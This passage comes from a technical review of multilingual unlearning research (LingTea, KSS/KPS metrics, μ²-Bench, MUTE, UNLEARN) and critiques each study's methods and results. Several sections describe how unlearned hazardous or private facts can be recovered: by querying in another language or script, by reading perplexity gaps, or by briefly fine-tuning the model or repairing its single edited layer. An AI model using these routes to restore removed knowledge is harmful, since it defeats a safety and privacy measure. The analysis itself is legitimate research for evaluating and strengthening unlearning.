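On the 32 facts, LingTea cut BLOOM-3B's English accuracy from 50 to 20 per cent and left its accuracy on other English facts at 47 per cent. It had little effect on the smallest XGLM model, whose English accuracy fell from 28 to 25 per cent, or from nine facts to eight. Unlearning English separately had reduced that model's English accuracy to 5 per cent. Choi and colleagues suggest that sampling some languages more often might help, but did not test this. A developer can't assume that a model has forgotten a fact in a particular language just because the forget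 set included that language.

### A fact that survives in one language

Choi and colleagues report a score for each language, so their results don't show whether the same facts survive in several languages. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces two metrics designed to follow each fact across languages.

One experiment used 19 questions about each of 200 invented people, with all 3,800 question-answer pairs in five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish) and five low-resource ones (Bengali, Hebrew, Tamil, Afrikaans and Albanian). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on the facts in eight of these languages and then made to unlearn them in the same eight. Afrikaans and Spanish were held out from both steps. The forget sets contained 1, 3 or 5 per cent of the facts (38, 114 or 190).

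The **Knowledge Separability Score** (KSS) starts with a forgetting score for each fact $i$ over a set of languages $\mathbb{L}$:

$$S_i = 1 - \frac{1}{|\mathbb{L}|}\sum_{l \in \mathbb{L}} s_{i,l}.$$

Here $s_{i,l}$ is 1 if a judge model accepts the answer in language $l$ and 0 if it doesn't. A second version uses the probability of the recorded answer instead. KSS-ROC is the chance that a randomly chosen target fact has a higher $S_i$ than a randomly chosen retained fact, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means the model has forgotten the targets no more than the retained facts.

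KSS-PR is stricter when the forget set is small. It ranks all facts by $S_i$ and measures what share of the top-ranked facts are targets. If there are 38 targets and 5 per cent of the 3,762 retained facts rank above all of them, KSS-ROC is 0.95 but KSS-PR is about 0.09.

The **Knowledge Persistence Score** (KPS) takes the target facts that the model has lost in a base language $b$, a set written $I_b$, and asks what share of them it still gives in a group $C$ of other languages:

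$$\text{KPS}(b, C) = \frac{\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{i \in I_b} s_{i,c}}{|C|\,|I_b|}.$$

A small case shows what each metric captures. Two models had to forget four facts about a person, and an experimenter asks for them in English, German, Tamil and Hebrew:

| Target fact | Model A still gives it in | Model B still gives it in |
|---|---|---|
| Job | all four languages | English only |
| Hobby | no language | German only |
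| Pet | no language | Tamil only |
| Home city | no language | Hebrew only |

Both models score 25 per cent in every language, so their averages are identical, but across the languages a user can get only one fact from model A and all four from model B.

KPS distinguishes the two models. Model B has lost three facts in English but still gives one of them in each of the other languages, so its KPS from English is 1/3. Model A's is 0, because every fact it has lost in English is also lost in the other languages. But Model A still gives the job in all four languages, and KPS doesn't count facts that survive in English. A low KPS therefore indicates successful unlearning only if the ordinary scores are also low.

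KSS ranks the models in the wrong order for a privacy request. Model A's forgetting scores are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and model B's are all 0.75. If four retained facts score 0, 0, 0 and 0.5 in both models, each target in model B scores higher than every retained fact, so model B's KSS-ROC is a perfect 1.00. Model A's is 13.5/16, or 0.84. Because $S_i$ is an average over languages, it can hide a fact's survival in a single language. KPS also averages over pairs of languages, so neither metric measures the share of facts that a user could get in at least one language.

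### Results by method

Hwang and colleagues compared gradient ascent, gradient difference, gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions, and NPO. They also tried pruning, which removes units that respond more strongly to the forget set than to the retain set. The table gives results for the 38-fact forget set, based on the judge's verdicts. Higher KSS and lower KPS are better. "Included" refers to the eight languages used for teaching and unlearning.

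| | KSS-ROC, included | KSS-ROC, held-out | KSS-PR, included | KPS, included | KPS, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Gradient difference | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Gradient ascent with penalty | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| NPO | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Pruning | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

After gradient ascent, the model could still give nearly half of the facts it had lost in one forget-set language when asked in another. NPO reduced this to 15 per cent, but a user who tried all seven other languages might still get anywhere from 15 to 100 per cent of those facts in at least one of them. Pruning had the lowest KPS, but its low KSS-PR shows that it also removed facts the model was supposed to keep. A check on Qwen3-4B gave similar results for NPO and pruning.

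In 13 of the 15 combinations of method and forget-set size, facts lost in English were the least likely to survive in the other included languages. With NPO and 114 target facts, 17 per cent of the facts lost in English survived in the others, compared with 44 per cent of those lost in Tamil. English may be the last language in which the model loses a fact. If so, testing in English after joint unlearning would be more informative than testing in Tamil, though still not enough.

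Hwang and colleagues did not run English-only unlearning for comparison, so their results don't show how much the other seven languages contributed.

### Results in held-out languages

Hwang and colleagues conclude from the lower KSS for Afrikaans and Spanish that unlearning is harder in held-out languages. But KSS also falls when the model never knew the retained facts in those languages, because those facts then get high forgetting scores too. A model that had lost every target fact but knew only 32 per cent of the retained facts in either Afrikaans or Spanish would score 0.66, the same as NPO.

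The KPS values for held-out languages are also difficult to interpret, since a model can answer some questions correctly without remembering the facts. Guessing blindly from the lists of possible values would succeed about 5 per cent of the time. Some questions are even easier to guess, such as whether Bryan James smokes or vapes, or what the motto "Less but better" means to Natasha Decker. The score of 0.19 for gradient ascent is well above what guessing would give, but the 0.04 for pruning is not.

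*μ²-Bench* gives scores before and after unlearning, which makes the comparison easier. Hwang and colleagues taught Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B facts about 200 invented people in four languages, then had the models unlearn some of these people in the same languages. The four languages were either English, German, Indonesian and Afrikaans, which use the Latin alphabet, or Chinese, Greek, Macedonian and Thai, which do not. The researchers tuned every unlearning method to keep the probability of retained answers in these languages at 90 per cent of its earlier value. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about two forgotten people, first in the included languages and then in four held-out ones.

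| Model and forget languages | Before unlearning | Gradient difference | NPO | LingTea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Latin | 100 / 77 | 94 / 70 | 83 / 68 | 92 / 73 |
| Gemma, non-Latin | 100 / 79 | 74 / 56 | 80 / 69 | 79 / 54 |
| Qwen, Latin | 100 / 43 | 48 / 23 | 57 / 26 | 43 / 18 |
| Qwen, non-Latin | 99 / 27 | 11 / 5 | 9 / 5 | 14 / 4 |

Forgetting generally carried over well to languages left out of the forget set. With LingTea and the Latin forget set, Qwen lost 57 per cent of its correct answers in the included languages and 58 per cent in the held-out ones. With the non-Latin set, it lost 86 per cent in both. Forgetting carried over less completely with NPO, which removed 91 per cent of correct answers in the included languages and 81 per cent in the held-out ones. This fits the earlier experiments on Gemma 2, where unlearning in the teaching language also removed most of what the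 model could answer in other languages.

Gemma 3 kept at least 74 per cent of its correct answers even in the languages included in the forget set, so its main problem is weak unlearning rather than transfer between languages. The limit on damage to retained facts may have prevented stronger unlearning.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that multilingual unlearning needs methods designed for it, because LingTea came first in 58 of 84 comparisons in included languages and 72 of 84 in held-out ones. All the methods used the same forget languages, so LingTea's lead must come from another difference, such as how it protects retained text. The tuning rule protected retained facts only in the included languages, so some of LingTea's larger drops in held-out languages could be general damage. But its KSS also rose in those languages, which suggests that much of the forgetting was specific to the targets.

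A model can still give the forgotten answer in a language outside the forget set. In the earlier study by Hwang and colleagues, unlearning in all the test languages largely eliminated language confusion. In *μ²-Bench*, however, one model answered an English question with "wolves" before unlearning and with "lobos", the Spanish word for wolves, afterwards, although Spanish was in neither forget set. The researchers measured the next-word probabilities at that point and found that "lobos" had become the most likely word. This is only one example, but it supports their hypothesis that probability moves from the penalised word to its translation.

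### Teaching languages missing from the forget set

In both of these benchmarks, the forget languages were exactly the teaching languages. A developer dealing with real data can easily miss one.

Xiang and colleagues tested this with facts they taught Qwen2.5-7B in English, Chinese and Russian. The table shows the entailment score before unlearning and its change after unlearning in one language. They held out German and Turkish.

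| | English | Chinese | Russian | German | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 97 | 97 | 87 | 19 | 7 |
| After unlearning in English | −93 | −9 | −4 | −3 | +3 |
| After unlearning in Chinese | −10 | −87 | −2 | +1 | +3 |

Qwen lost almost all the facts in the language of the forget set but kept most of them in the other two teaching languages. It also kept most of the few facts it could recall in German. When Qwen had learned the facts only in English, unlearning in English reduced its German score from 11 to 4. When it had also learned them in Chinese and Russian, the score fell only from 19 to 16. A held-out language such as German may therefore keep leaking the facts until the forget set covers all the teaching languages.

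The size of this effect will vary with the model, since Aya lost more across languages than Qwen did. Lu and Koehn's forget set in 20 languages showed that adding languages at random is no substitute for finding the right ones. Their perplexity test finds those languages more reliably than asking the model questions, because a correct answer in French could come from French training text or carry over from another language.

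### What extra languages cost

Without random sampling, the amount of training grows with the number of languages. The largest forget set in *Knowledge Beyond Language* has 190 facts, or 1,520 question-answer pairs in eight languages, and Hwang and colleagues trained on it for up to ten passes. The retain set also needs translating, because the one-language retain sets that Shao and colleagues used gave little protection in other languages.

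Larger forget sets also make it harder to protect what the model should keep. Hwang and colleagues selected models by how well they preserved retained answers, and cut NPO's learning rate by about two thirds when moving from the 38-fact set to the 190-fact set. KSS-ROC in the included languages fell from 0.91 on the smaller set to 0.59 on the larger one. Choi and colleagues found that forgetting became harder as they increased their 32 sentences by up to four times, and that unlearning them in successive batches gave no significant improvement.

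Stronger unlearning can reveal which text was removed. LingTea raised BLOOM-3B's average perplexity on the English forget sentences from 42 to 21 million, but on other English sentences only from 43 to 51. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities could use this gap to identify the forgotten sentences. A model never trained on those sentences would not show such a gap.

It is less clear how much harm translation errors do, because none of these studies compares a machine-translated forget set with a human-translated version of the same text. Their quality checks also differ. Native speakers approved Farashah and colleagues' translations, but most of the sentences they checked were very short and so less likely to contain errors. For *μ²-Bench*, non-native speakers checked the translations by reading them machine-translated back into English. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that this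 can miss awkward grammar and unnatural wording.

The planted-fact experiments probably understate the problem, because they use the same translations to teach and to unlearn. If a Thai sentence contains a mistake, the model learns the mistake and the forget set targets that same sentence. A developer removing a real fact would use new Thai text, which might differ from the text the model was trained on, for example in the spelling of a person's name. Bronec and Helcl plan a data set closer to this situation, with human-checked translations of real facts that models learned in pretraining. They will start with about 1,000 items per language in a small group of European languages, including Czech, Slovak, Norwegian and Greek.

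## Unlearning aimed at shared layers and shared weight directions

Some researchers have changed where in the model unlearning acts instead of adding languages to the forget set. If a model handles German and Hindi questions through partly the same internal representation, damaging a fact there might remove it from both languages, even if the forget data is in neither. Xiang and colleagues drew a similar inference after finding that questions in one language retrieved facts that the model could state only in another. Two methods try to exploit this overlap. MUTE updates a single layer in which languages have similar representations, and UNLEARN subtracts a set of directions from the model's weights.

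### How MUTE chooses a layer

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu, 2026) starts from a common account of multilingual models, in which early layers handle the form of a particular language, middle layers represent meaning in a way that many languages share, and late layers produce the words of one language. Its method, MUTE (Multilingual Unlearning via Targeted Erasure), uses two measures to locate the middle layers, then freezes every layer except one of them.

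Centered kernel alignment (CKA) tests whether a layer sees the same pattern of similarities among questions in two languages. Li and colleagues take a set of questions in English and record the layer's hidden state at the last token of each. The dot products between all pairs of these states form a matrix $K$, which is a map of the questions that the layer treats as alike. The Spanish translations give a second map, $L$. The score is

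$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\;\text{HSIC}(L,L)}},$$

where HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, centres both maps and adds up the products of their matching entries. Two maps with the same pattern score 1. MUTE averages the score over all pairs of languages.

The Linguistic Regions Development Score (LRDS), which MUTE adapts from *Converging to a Lingua Franca* (2024), tests whether sentences look alike merely because they are in the same language. It uses only pairs of sentences with different meanings:

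$$\text{LRDS} = \mathrm{E}[\cos \mid \text{same language}] - \mathrm{E}[\cos \mid \text{different languages}],$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of the two sentences' hidden states. If unrelated English sentences have an average similarity of 0.62, and English sentences have one of 0.60 with unrelated Spanish sentences, the score is 0.02. A score near zero means that the language of a sentence makes little difference.

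Li and colleagues place a layer in the language-agnostic region if its CKA is at least the average over all layers and its LRDS is at most $\alpha$ times the lowest LRDS of any layer. The region covers layers 8 to 23 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, layers 19 to 24 in Qwen2.5-7B, and layers 5 to 22 in BLOOM-7B. Within the region, MUTE usually picks the earliest layer at which CKA is close to its peak, which is layer 9 in Llama, 19 in Qwen and 5 in BLOOM.

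Applying the rule takes more judgement than one would expect from its formulas. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ separately for each model, at 2.5, 1.5 and 4.4, and recommend choosing it by looking at the curves. What counts as "language-agnostic" also depends on the model. The lowest LRDS of any Qwen layer is 0.029, three times the maximum the rule allows in Llama.

More fundamentally, neither measure compares a question with its own translation. Suppose a layer gives three English questions the states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and gives their Spanish translations the same states rotated by 90 degrees: (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −1). Each English state is then at a right angle to its translation's state, so a change can disturb one without disturbing the other. Yet CKA is still 1, its maximum, because rotating all the states together doesn't change their dot products with each other, and LRDS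 is −0.47, which Li and colleagues would read as grouping by meaning. *Converging to a Lingua Franca* defines a separate score for how closely hidden states follow meaning, but MUTE doesn't use it.

### Updating layers at different depths

For their main test, Li and colleagues trained Llama on 203 high-school chemistry questions, a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, and 2,000 questions about history and law, all in seven languages. They then made the model unlearn the chemistry using forget and retain sets in English, Spanish and Portuguese only. The model had also learned the answers in German, French, Hindi and Italian, so these languages are a harder test of unlearning than a language not used in training on the questions.

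The unlearning algorithm was RMU, which scrambles a layer's hidden states instead of penalising particular answers. In outline, it minimises

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathrm{E}_F\,\lVert h_l(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{E}_R\,\lVert h_l(x) - h_l^{0}(x)\rVert^2.$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the hidden state at layer $l$, $u$ is a fixed random vector, $c$ scales $u$ to a typical size, and $h_l^{0}$ is the hidden state in a frozen copy of the model. Training rewards the model for moving its hidden states on chemistry questions towards the random vector and for keeping those on history and law questions unchanged. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the languages in each group.

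| Layer updated | Chemistry, forget-set languages | Chemistry, other languages | History and law, forget-set languages | History and law, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama, never taught | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Taught, before unlearning | 78 | 73 | 69 | 52 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 47 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 62 | 32 |
| 9 (MUTE's choice) | 2 | 1 | 65 | 47 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 67 | 50 |
| 30 | 77 | 72 | 69 | 52 |

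Updating layer 2 wiped out knowledge of history and law in the four languages outside the forget set. Li and colleagues attribute this to the role of early layers in basic language processing. The retain set also covered only three languages, so nothing in the objective protected German or Hindi. Updates at layers 9 and 16 made chemistry scores collapse in all seven languages but left most of the other knowledge intact. The result hardly changed when the forget set was in German, French and Italian instead.

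Unlearning at layer 30 had almost no effect, even in English. Li and colleagues infer that the model has already retrieved the answer by this depth, but it is more likely that the training barely changed the chemistry states. If it had driven them towards a random vector, the two remaining layers could hardly have restored the right answers. They report that other learning rates and longer training didn't help, so it remains unclear why the optimisation failed at this layer.

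Their comparison with ordinary unlearning also doesn't isolate the effect of layer choice. Gradient ascent on all layers, with the same three languages, cut the chemistry score to 1 per cent but left only 20 per cent on history and law, compared with 55 per cent for MUTE. A gentler setting kept 62 per cent on history and law but left chemistry at 56 per cent. Unlike gradient ascent, MUTE updates only one layer and uses RMU with a retain term. Running RMU on all layers would show how much of MUTE's advantage comes from the choice of layer.

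### Layers outside the chosen region

MUTE's central claim is that the region predicts which layers will work, which can be checked against the results for the other algorithms and models. SimNPO is the simplified form of NPO that Shao and colleagues also tested. SLUG takes a single large step along the gradient. Li and colleagues apply it only to the attention weights of one layer, deeper in the region than they do the other two algorithms. The table averages accuracy over all tested languages.

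| Model and algorithm | Layer | In the region? | Chemistry | History and law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama, before unlearning** | | | 75 | 59 |
| SimNPO | 3 | no | 1 | 60 |
| | 9 | yes | 0 | 59 |
| | 18 | yes | 4 | 58 |
| | 30 | no | 69 | 58 |
| SLUG | 9 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| | 20 | yes | 35 | 31 |
| | 30 | no | 75 | 60 |
| **Qwen, before unlearning** | | | 43 | 15 |
| RMU | 2 | no | 0 | 5 |
| | 12 | no | 2 | 12 |
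| | 15 | no | 28 | 13 |
| | 19 | yes | 16 | 13 |
| | 23 | yes | 34 | 14 |
| **BLOOM, before unlearning** | | | 14 | 8 |
| RMU | 2 | no | 0 | 6 |
| | 5 | yes | 0 | 6 |
| | 15 | yes | 0 | 4 |
| | 29 | no | 13 | 8 |

Unlearning at layers close to the output failed every time, but the region is otherwise a poor guide to which layer to use. With SimNPO, layer 3 did as well as MUTE's layer 9, so the collapse at early layers doesn't reflect a general fact about where languages are processed. In Qwen, unlearning at layer 12, which is outside the region, removed nearly all the chemistry knowledge with a small loss of other knowledge, while MUTE's layer 19 left more than a third of the original chemistry score. Li and colleagues present Qwen's layer 23 as an example of going too deep, but it is inside the region by their own thresholds. It is also the layer SLUG should have used under the rule of choosing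 the deepest layer in the region. SLUG was instead applied at layer 20, where it removed about half of both the chemistry and the other knowledge.

The BLOOM results are weak evidence because the model had learned little of the material. Even after training, it correctly answered only 14 per cent of the chemistry questions and 8 per cent of the others.

In these tests, unlearning did spread to other languages. At Qwen's layer 19, the chemistry score fell to 15 per cent in the nine languages outside the forget set and to 19 per cent in the three inside it. A simpler rule would have worked at least as well as CKA and LRDS: update a layer in the first half of the model and check the retained subjects in several languages.

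### Why one per cent is too low

The chemistry questions are multiple choice with four options, so random guessing would score about 25 per cent. The original Llama scored only 3 to 12 per cent, depending on the language. Most of its failures must therefore have a cause other than ignorance, probably the form of its replies. If so, the training taught the model how to answer such questions as well as what to answer.

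After MUTE, the chemistry score was between 0 and 2 per cent, below both the original model and random choice. A model that had only lost its chemistry knowledge could still pick an option. The unlearned model seems to have stopped giving usable answers to questions that look like chemistry, so the scores don't show how much of that knowledge remains. Li and colleagues also used the same questions for teaching, unlearning and testing, and all the retained subjects are far from chemistry. Tests on new chemistry questions, and on physics or biology, would show how much chemistry knowledge MUTE removed and whether it also affected related subjects.

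Li and colleagues support their claim of real removal with a logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate hidden state to show which words the model would predict from it. For English chemistry questions, the probability of the right answer was 23 per cent in the original Llama, 29 per cent after training and 1.5 per cent after MUTE at layer 9. A model that had lost only what it learned in training would be near 23 per cent, so the drop to 1.5 fits a scrambled signal better than an absent fact. Updating layer 2 gave a similar figure, 1.4 per cent, so this part of the test doesn't single out the middle layers either. The lens would also miss an answer encoded in a form that the output step doesn't use.

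Overshooting may make forgetting look more widespread than it is. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by stopping each run once 95 per cent of the gap between the taught model and a retrained reference had closed in the unlearning language. They taught and unlearned TOFU and other material in one language at a time and tested 174 combinations of language and script. When both question and answer were in another language, RMU closed 64 per cent of the gap on average and SimNPO closed 82 per cent. In the language that lost least, RMU left 75 per cent of the gap open. MUTE used three forget languages and one chosen layer, so its transfer may really be better, but showing that would require a run with the same stopping rule.

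### How UNLEARN finds and subtracts a set of facts

*UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2024) presents a three-step method that looks for a task in the model's weights rather than in its hidden states.

1. **Find the task's directions.** Start with a network of the same shape but with random weights, and train it on the task one layer at a time, freezing each layer when it stops improving. Force each trained matrix into the form $T = FG$, where $F$ is tall and narrow and $G$ is short and wide. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a width of 16 reduces about 16.8 million adjustable numbers to 131,072. The training therefore has to concentrate on the few directions that matter most for the task.
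2. **Protect similar tasks.** Do the same for a task that the model should keep, giving a matrix $T_o$. Then remove from each main direction $v$ of $T$ whatever it shares with the main directions $u_j$ of $T_o$:

$$v' = v - \sum_j \frac{v \cdot u_j}{u_j \cdot u_j}\,u_j.$$

3. **Subtract the rest.** Rebuild a matrix $T'$ from the adjusted directions and compute $W' = W - T'$, where $W$ is the model's original weight matrix.

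If the direction for the task to forget is (1, 1) and the direction for the task to keep is (1, 0), the adjusted direction is (0, 1). Subtracting along it does not change the first coordinate.

Lizzo and Heck call this subspace projection, but subtracting $T'$ from the weights is a different operation. If the weights have a component of 5 along some direction and $T'$ has a component of 2, subtraction leaves 3, while projecting out that direction would leave 0. It is also not obvious why directions found in a network that started from random weights should match those in the trained model.

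Results on English tasks support the method. Lizzo and Heck removed GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from Llama 2 70B. Without the protective step, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 48 to 2 per cent, but accuracy on plain arithmetic also fell, from 99 to 63 per cent. With protection, GSM8K fell to 9 per cent and arithmetic only to 96. When they instead removed arithmetic and protected GSM8K, accuracy on arithmetic was still 83 per cent. Lizzo and Heck suggest that nearly everything in arithmetic is also part of GSM8K, so protecting GSM8K also protects arithmetic. Similarly, protecting facts about the authors to be kept could also protect facts about the author to be removed, if the two sets of facts share most of their directions.

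### Llama 3 after English unlearning

*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, also by Lizzo and Heck, applies UNLEARN to the largest TOFU forget set. The set is translated into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and the Hindi and Chinese versions also come in Latin letters. A forget quality above 0.1 counts as success. Utility combines nine measures of what the model can still do.

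The table gives the results for Llama 3 after English unlearning. The middle column shows the p-values converted into differences from the retrained reference, assuming one test on all 400 questions. The threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a difference of 0.087.

| Asked in | Forget quality | Difference, before and after | Utility, before and after | Utility kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.29, 0.07 | 0.623, 0.605 | 97% |
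| Italian | 0.249 | 0.31, 0.07 | 0.610, 0.517 | 85% |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 0.27, 0.08 | 0.592, 0.511 | 86% |
| Romanized Hindi | 0.174 | 0.26, 0.08 | 0.529, 0.410 | 78% |
| Hindi | 0.0396 | 0.31, 0.10 | 0.410, 0.284 | 69% |

Hindi missed the threshold by only about one percentage point. The abstract's claim of "minimal degradation" fits English but not Hindi, where the model lost nearly a third of its utility. After unlearning in Hindi instead, Llama 3 kept 94 per cent of its utility in Hindi but only 64 to 69 per cent in English, Spanish and Italian, and the facts didn't pass the test for forgetting in any of those three languages. UNLEARN thus reduces utility most in languages that the experimenter didn't use for unlearning.

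On Llama 3, nine of the 20 pairs of different language versions passed. All six pairs among English, Spanish and Italian passed, but only three of the 14 involving Hindi in either script did. In Mistral 7B, an older model trained mainly on English, UNLEARN failed on Spanish questions even after unlearning in Spanish. Lizzo and Heck attribute such failures to the model's weak Spanish, but Mistral's utility before unlearning was 0.65 in both Spanish and English.

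Their description of the main score, forget quality, contains an error. They describe it as a comparison with the original model's outputs, so a high p-value would mean that unlearning had changed nothing detectable. They can't have calculated it that way, because the model before unlearning scores about $10^{-15}$, while a model compared with itself would score 1. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* gives the usual definition, which uses a reference model trained only on the retained authors.

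Some results also differ between tables in the same paper. When both the unlearning and the questions are in English, Mixtral, another Mistral model, has a forget quality of 0.334 in one table and 0.215 in another, both passing values. When Llama 4 is questioned in Hindi after unlearning in romanized Hindi, its forget quality is 0.285 (a pass) in one table and 0.085 (a fail) in two others.

UNLEARN does far better than the six other methods in these experiments. After Llama 3 was unlearned in English, none of the six reached the threshold in Spanish. However, UNLEARN's inventors ran the comparison and cite their own patent application for the method, and the baselines did surprisingly badly. Gradient difference cut Llama 3's Spanish utility from 0.59 to 0.05 while keeping 94 per cent of its English utility. When Farashah and colleagues used gradient difference on Aya, knowledge of the other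 authors fell only slightly in other languages, though their forget set was much smaller. Independent runs with carefully tuned baselines would show how large UNLEARN's advantage is.

*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, also by Lizzo and Heck and dated October 2026, takes its cross-lingual figures from the January experiments, so it is not such a test. It adds a check of the translations, in which bilingual reviewers passed 96.5 per cent of 400 Hindi examples and between 93 and 99 per cent in the other versions. Translation errors are therefore unlikely to explain Hindi's large loss of utility, but a few per cent of faulty questions could matter to a result that missed the threshold so narrowly.

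### Joint unlearning with one language left out

Lizzo and Heck also unlearned every language version except one, then asked about the authors in the omitted language. The table compares the resulting forget quality with the best result from unlearning any other single version and with the result from unlearning the omitted version itself.

| Model | Left out | Best single other version | All others together | The left-out version itself |
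|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | English | 0.254 | 0.310 | 0.369 |
| | Spanish | 0.218 | 0.423 | 0.493 |
| | Italian | 0.293 | 0.350 | 0.460 |
| | Hindi | 0.085 or 0.285 | 0.123 | 0.188 |
| | Romanized Hindi | 0.173 | 0.185 | 0.267 |
| Magistral | English | 0.172 | 0.212 | 0.225 |
| | Spanish | 0.187 | 0.212 | 0.251 |
| | Italian | 0.211 | 0.210 | 0.248 |
| | Chinese | 0.127 | 0.141 | 0.181 |
| | Romanized Chinese | 0.092 | 0.180 | 0.219 |

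The improvement is common but not universal. Lizzo and Heck report it for "every single" left-out language, yet Magistral did no better in Italian after joint unlearning than after English unlearning alone. In Aya 23, joint unlearning scored lower in Spanish (0.165) than English unlearning alone (0.248). Whether Hindi improved in Llama 4 depends on which of the two published figures is right.

Joint unlearning also did less damage, leaving Llama 4 with 87 per cent of its Hindi utility, compared with 78 per cent after English unlearning. However, Lizzo and Heck treat romanized Hindi as a separate language, so the forget set for joint unlearning "without Hindi" apparently still included Hindi in Latin letters. Leaving out both versions would better simulate a language that the developer had missed.

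### One language in two scripts

If a model recognised facts purely by meaning, unlearning them in one script should also remove them in another. Lizzo and Heck found that this happened only partly with romanized Hindi and Chinese. The table gives forget quality for three models.

| Unlearned in → asked in | Llama 3, Hindi | Aya 23, Hindi | Aya 23, Chinese | Magistral, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
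| English → native script | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.046 | 0.021 |
| English → Latin letters | 0.174 | 0.149 | 0.153 | 0.086 |
| Latin letters → native script | 0.153 | 0.178 | 0.116 | 0.127 |
| Native script → Latin letters | 0.090 | 0.156 | 0.085 | 0.092 |
| Latin letters → English | 0.112 | 0.134 | 0.086 | 0.091 |
| Native script → English | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

After English unlearning, the models forget more in the romanized version than in the native script, and unlearning in the romanized version spreads better to English. The effect is weaker in Llama 4, where forget quality after English unlearning is 0.095 in romanized Hindi and 0.085 in Devanagari, the usual Hindi script. Lizzo and Heck conclude that meaning is mostly shared, but some of each fact depends on the script. In most of these cases, the models also had higher utility in Latin letters before unlearning, so the difference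 may partly reflect how well they handled each version.

Skow and colleagues found a much sharper divide when they unlearned with romanized Hindi questions and kept the answers in Devanagari. In one example, a question about an invented author's genre, the probability of the right answer fell from 0.54 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 when it was in Devanagari. They report the same weak transfer in the other direction and suggest that the methods block particular ways of asking without acting on the meaning of the question.

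The two studies may both be right, because Skow and colleagues tested RMU, SimNPO and gradient difference, and stopped each run at a fixed amount of forgetting in the language used for unlearning. But with ordinary methods, a user may be able to get around unlearning by switching languages.

### Removing what the languages share

To explain why forgetting spreads, Lizzo and Heck split the directions that UNLEARN finds for each language into a part common to all the languages, which they call an interlingua, and a remainder specific to each language. They then removed each part separately.

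Removing the shared part raised forget quality above the threshold in every language, while utility stayed high. Removing one language's remainder caused forgetting in that language, with a modest loss of utility there, and had little effect on other languages. Lizzo and Heck present this as causal evidence that the shared part carries the facts and the remainders add smaller details of script and word form.

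The second result complicates that reading, because if removing only the Hindi remainder makes the facts unavailable in Hindi, the shared part cannot supply the Hindi answer by itself. Both parts are then necessary for recall, and breaking a necessary part doesn't show that the fact was stored there. For example, the remainder might hold the ability to phrase answers about these authors in Hindi.

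It is also unclear what the shared part contains. Every language version asks the same kinds of question about the same invented authors, so training on each one teaches the same task as well as the same facts. Removing the part shared by a different set of facts, or random directions of the same size, would be a useful control, but Lizzo and Heck report neither. They also show the results only as graphs. Their other evidence of overlap is a t-SNE plot, which reduces many dimensions to two and doesn't preserve distances reliably. The protective step also needs clarifying, because they contrast the facts with "unrelated control tasks" in this analysis, but their 2024 paper explains that unrelated tasks have almost nothing in common for that step to protect.

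If the result holds, developers could choose whether to remove a fact from every language or from only one. Shao and colleagues found that no ordinary method allowed this choice.

### Low-resource languages and attempts at recovery

Neither method has reported results for a clearly low-resource language. Li and colleagues mention Swahili among their training languages but report no scores for it, and their main Llama tests included only one language with a non-Latin script, Hindi. Lizzo and Heck acknowledge that lower-resource languages remain untested. Languages with little training text may fit the shared representation less well. If so, unlearning aimed at that representation would not carry over to them.

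Skow and colleagues instead use shared representations to choose the languages of the forget set. For each pair of languages, their method COVER measures how much closer a sentence's hidden state is to its translation than to the nearest unrelated sentence. CKA and LRDS do not make this direct comparison. COVER then picks a small set of languages that together lie close to as many others as possible. Across three families of models, it reduced the knowledge left in languages outside the forget set by 8 to 27 per cent compared with uniform selection. The gains extended to real news articles with human translations into languages including Swahili and Bengali.

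Nobody has tested whether MUTE or UNLEARN withstands an attempt to recover the knowledge. A simple attack would be to train the unlearned model briefly on a few of the forgotten facts and check whether the others come back. MUTE looks especially vulnerable because it leaves 31 of Llama's 32 layers unchanged, and an attacker with the weights could try to repair the other one. UNLEARN alters more of the model, but a low forget score doesn't show that brief training couldn't reverse the unlearning. Lizzo and Heck themselves argue in their October paper that passing a fixed test is not evidence that information is inaccessible, and they leave attacks of this kind to future work.

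## Where facts are stored: evidence from inside the models

If a model still outputs an unlearned fact when prompted in Turkish, its weights must still encode that fact. They may contain a separate Turkish copy that English unlearning didn't reach, or a single shared copy that the model can no longer output in English. A developer would need forget data in Turkish to remove a separate copy, while a shared copy could allow the fact to reappear in English too.

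### Three ways to store a fact

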